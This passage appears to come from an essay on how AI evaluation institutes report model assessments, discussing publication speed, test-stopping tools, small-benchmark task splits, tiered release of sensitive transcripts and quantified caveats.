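Fuller reports take longer, and speed matters. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment a week after the model came out and a few days before the planned release of its weights, when defenders could still use the warning. Waiting for a tuned set-up could have made the warning less useful. The evaluators could publish results from the common set-up first and add tuned results later, with a version number and a list of changes. Naming the American models and explaining GLM-5.2's new score would have taken almost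 no extra time.

Evaluators can avoid some of the computing cost by using optstop, a tool from UK AISI that stops running a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues where the uncertainty is high. This could free some of the budget for a second scaffold.

Tuning also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. If evaluators kept 20–30% of ExploitBench's 41 tasks for that score, they would have only 8 to 12, and one task could change the result by about ten percentage points. The network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. For small benchmarks, evaluators could tune on a different but similar set of tasks.

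Publishing everything would create security problems. Transcripts from ExploitBench may contain attack code for real flaws in Chrome, and transcripts from PortBench would reveal its private tasks. ISED proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and to the model's developer. The public could get counts of successes and failures by cause, while AISI or another institute could examine PortBench's transcripts. ISED also recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps including invented examples in the description, so that outsiders can judge its quality without seeing it.

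A report can also have so many caveats that readers skip them all. Reuel and colleagues address this by presenting the same record in two views, one for researchers and one for policy readers. Their scheme accepts partly completed records, because earlier schemes required so much manual work that few people used them.

Caveats are also easier to rank by importance when they state the size and direction of an effect. For example, CAISI noted that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt. Readers can use this to judge whether GLM-5.2's narrow lead over V4 Pro in mathematics would remain without the prompt. A general caveat such as "scaffolds may affect results" is only slightly shorter, but it applies to every agent test and gives readers nothing to act on.
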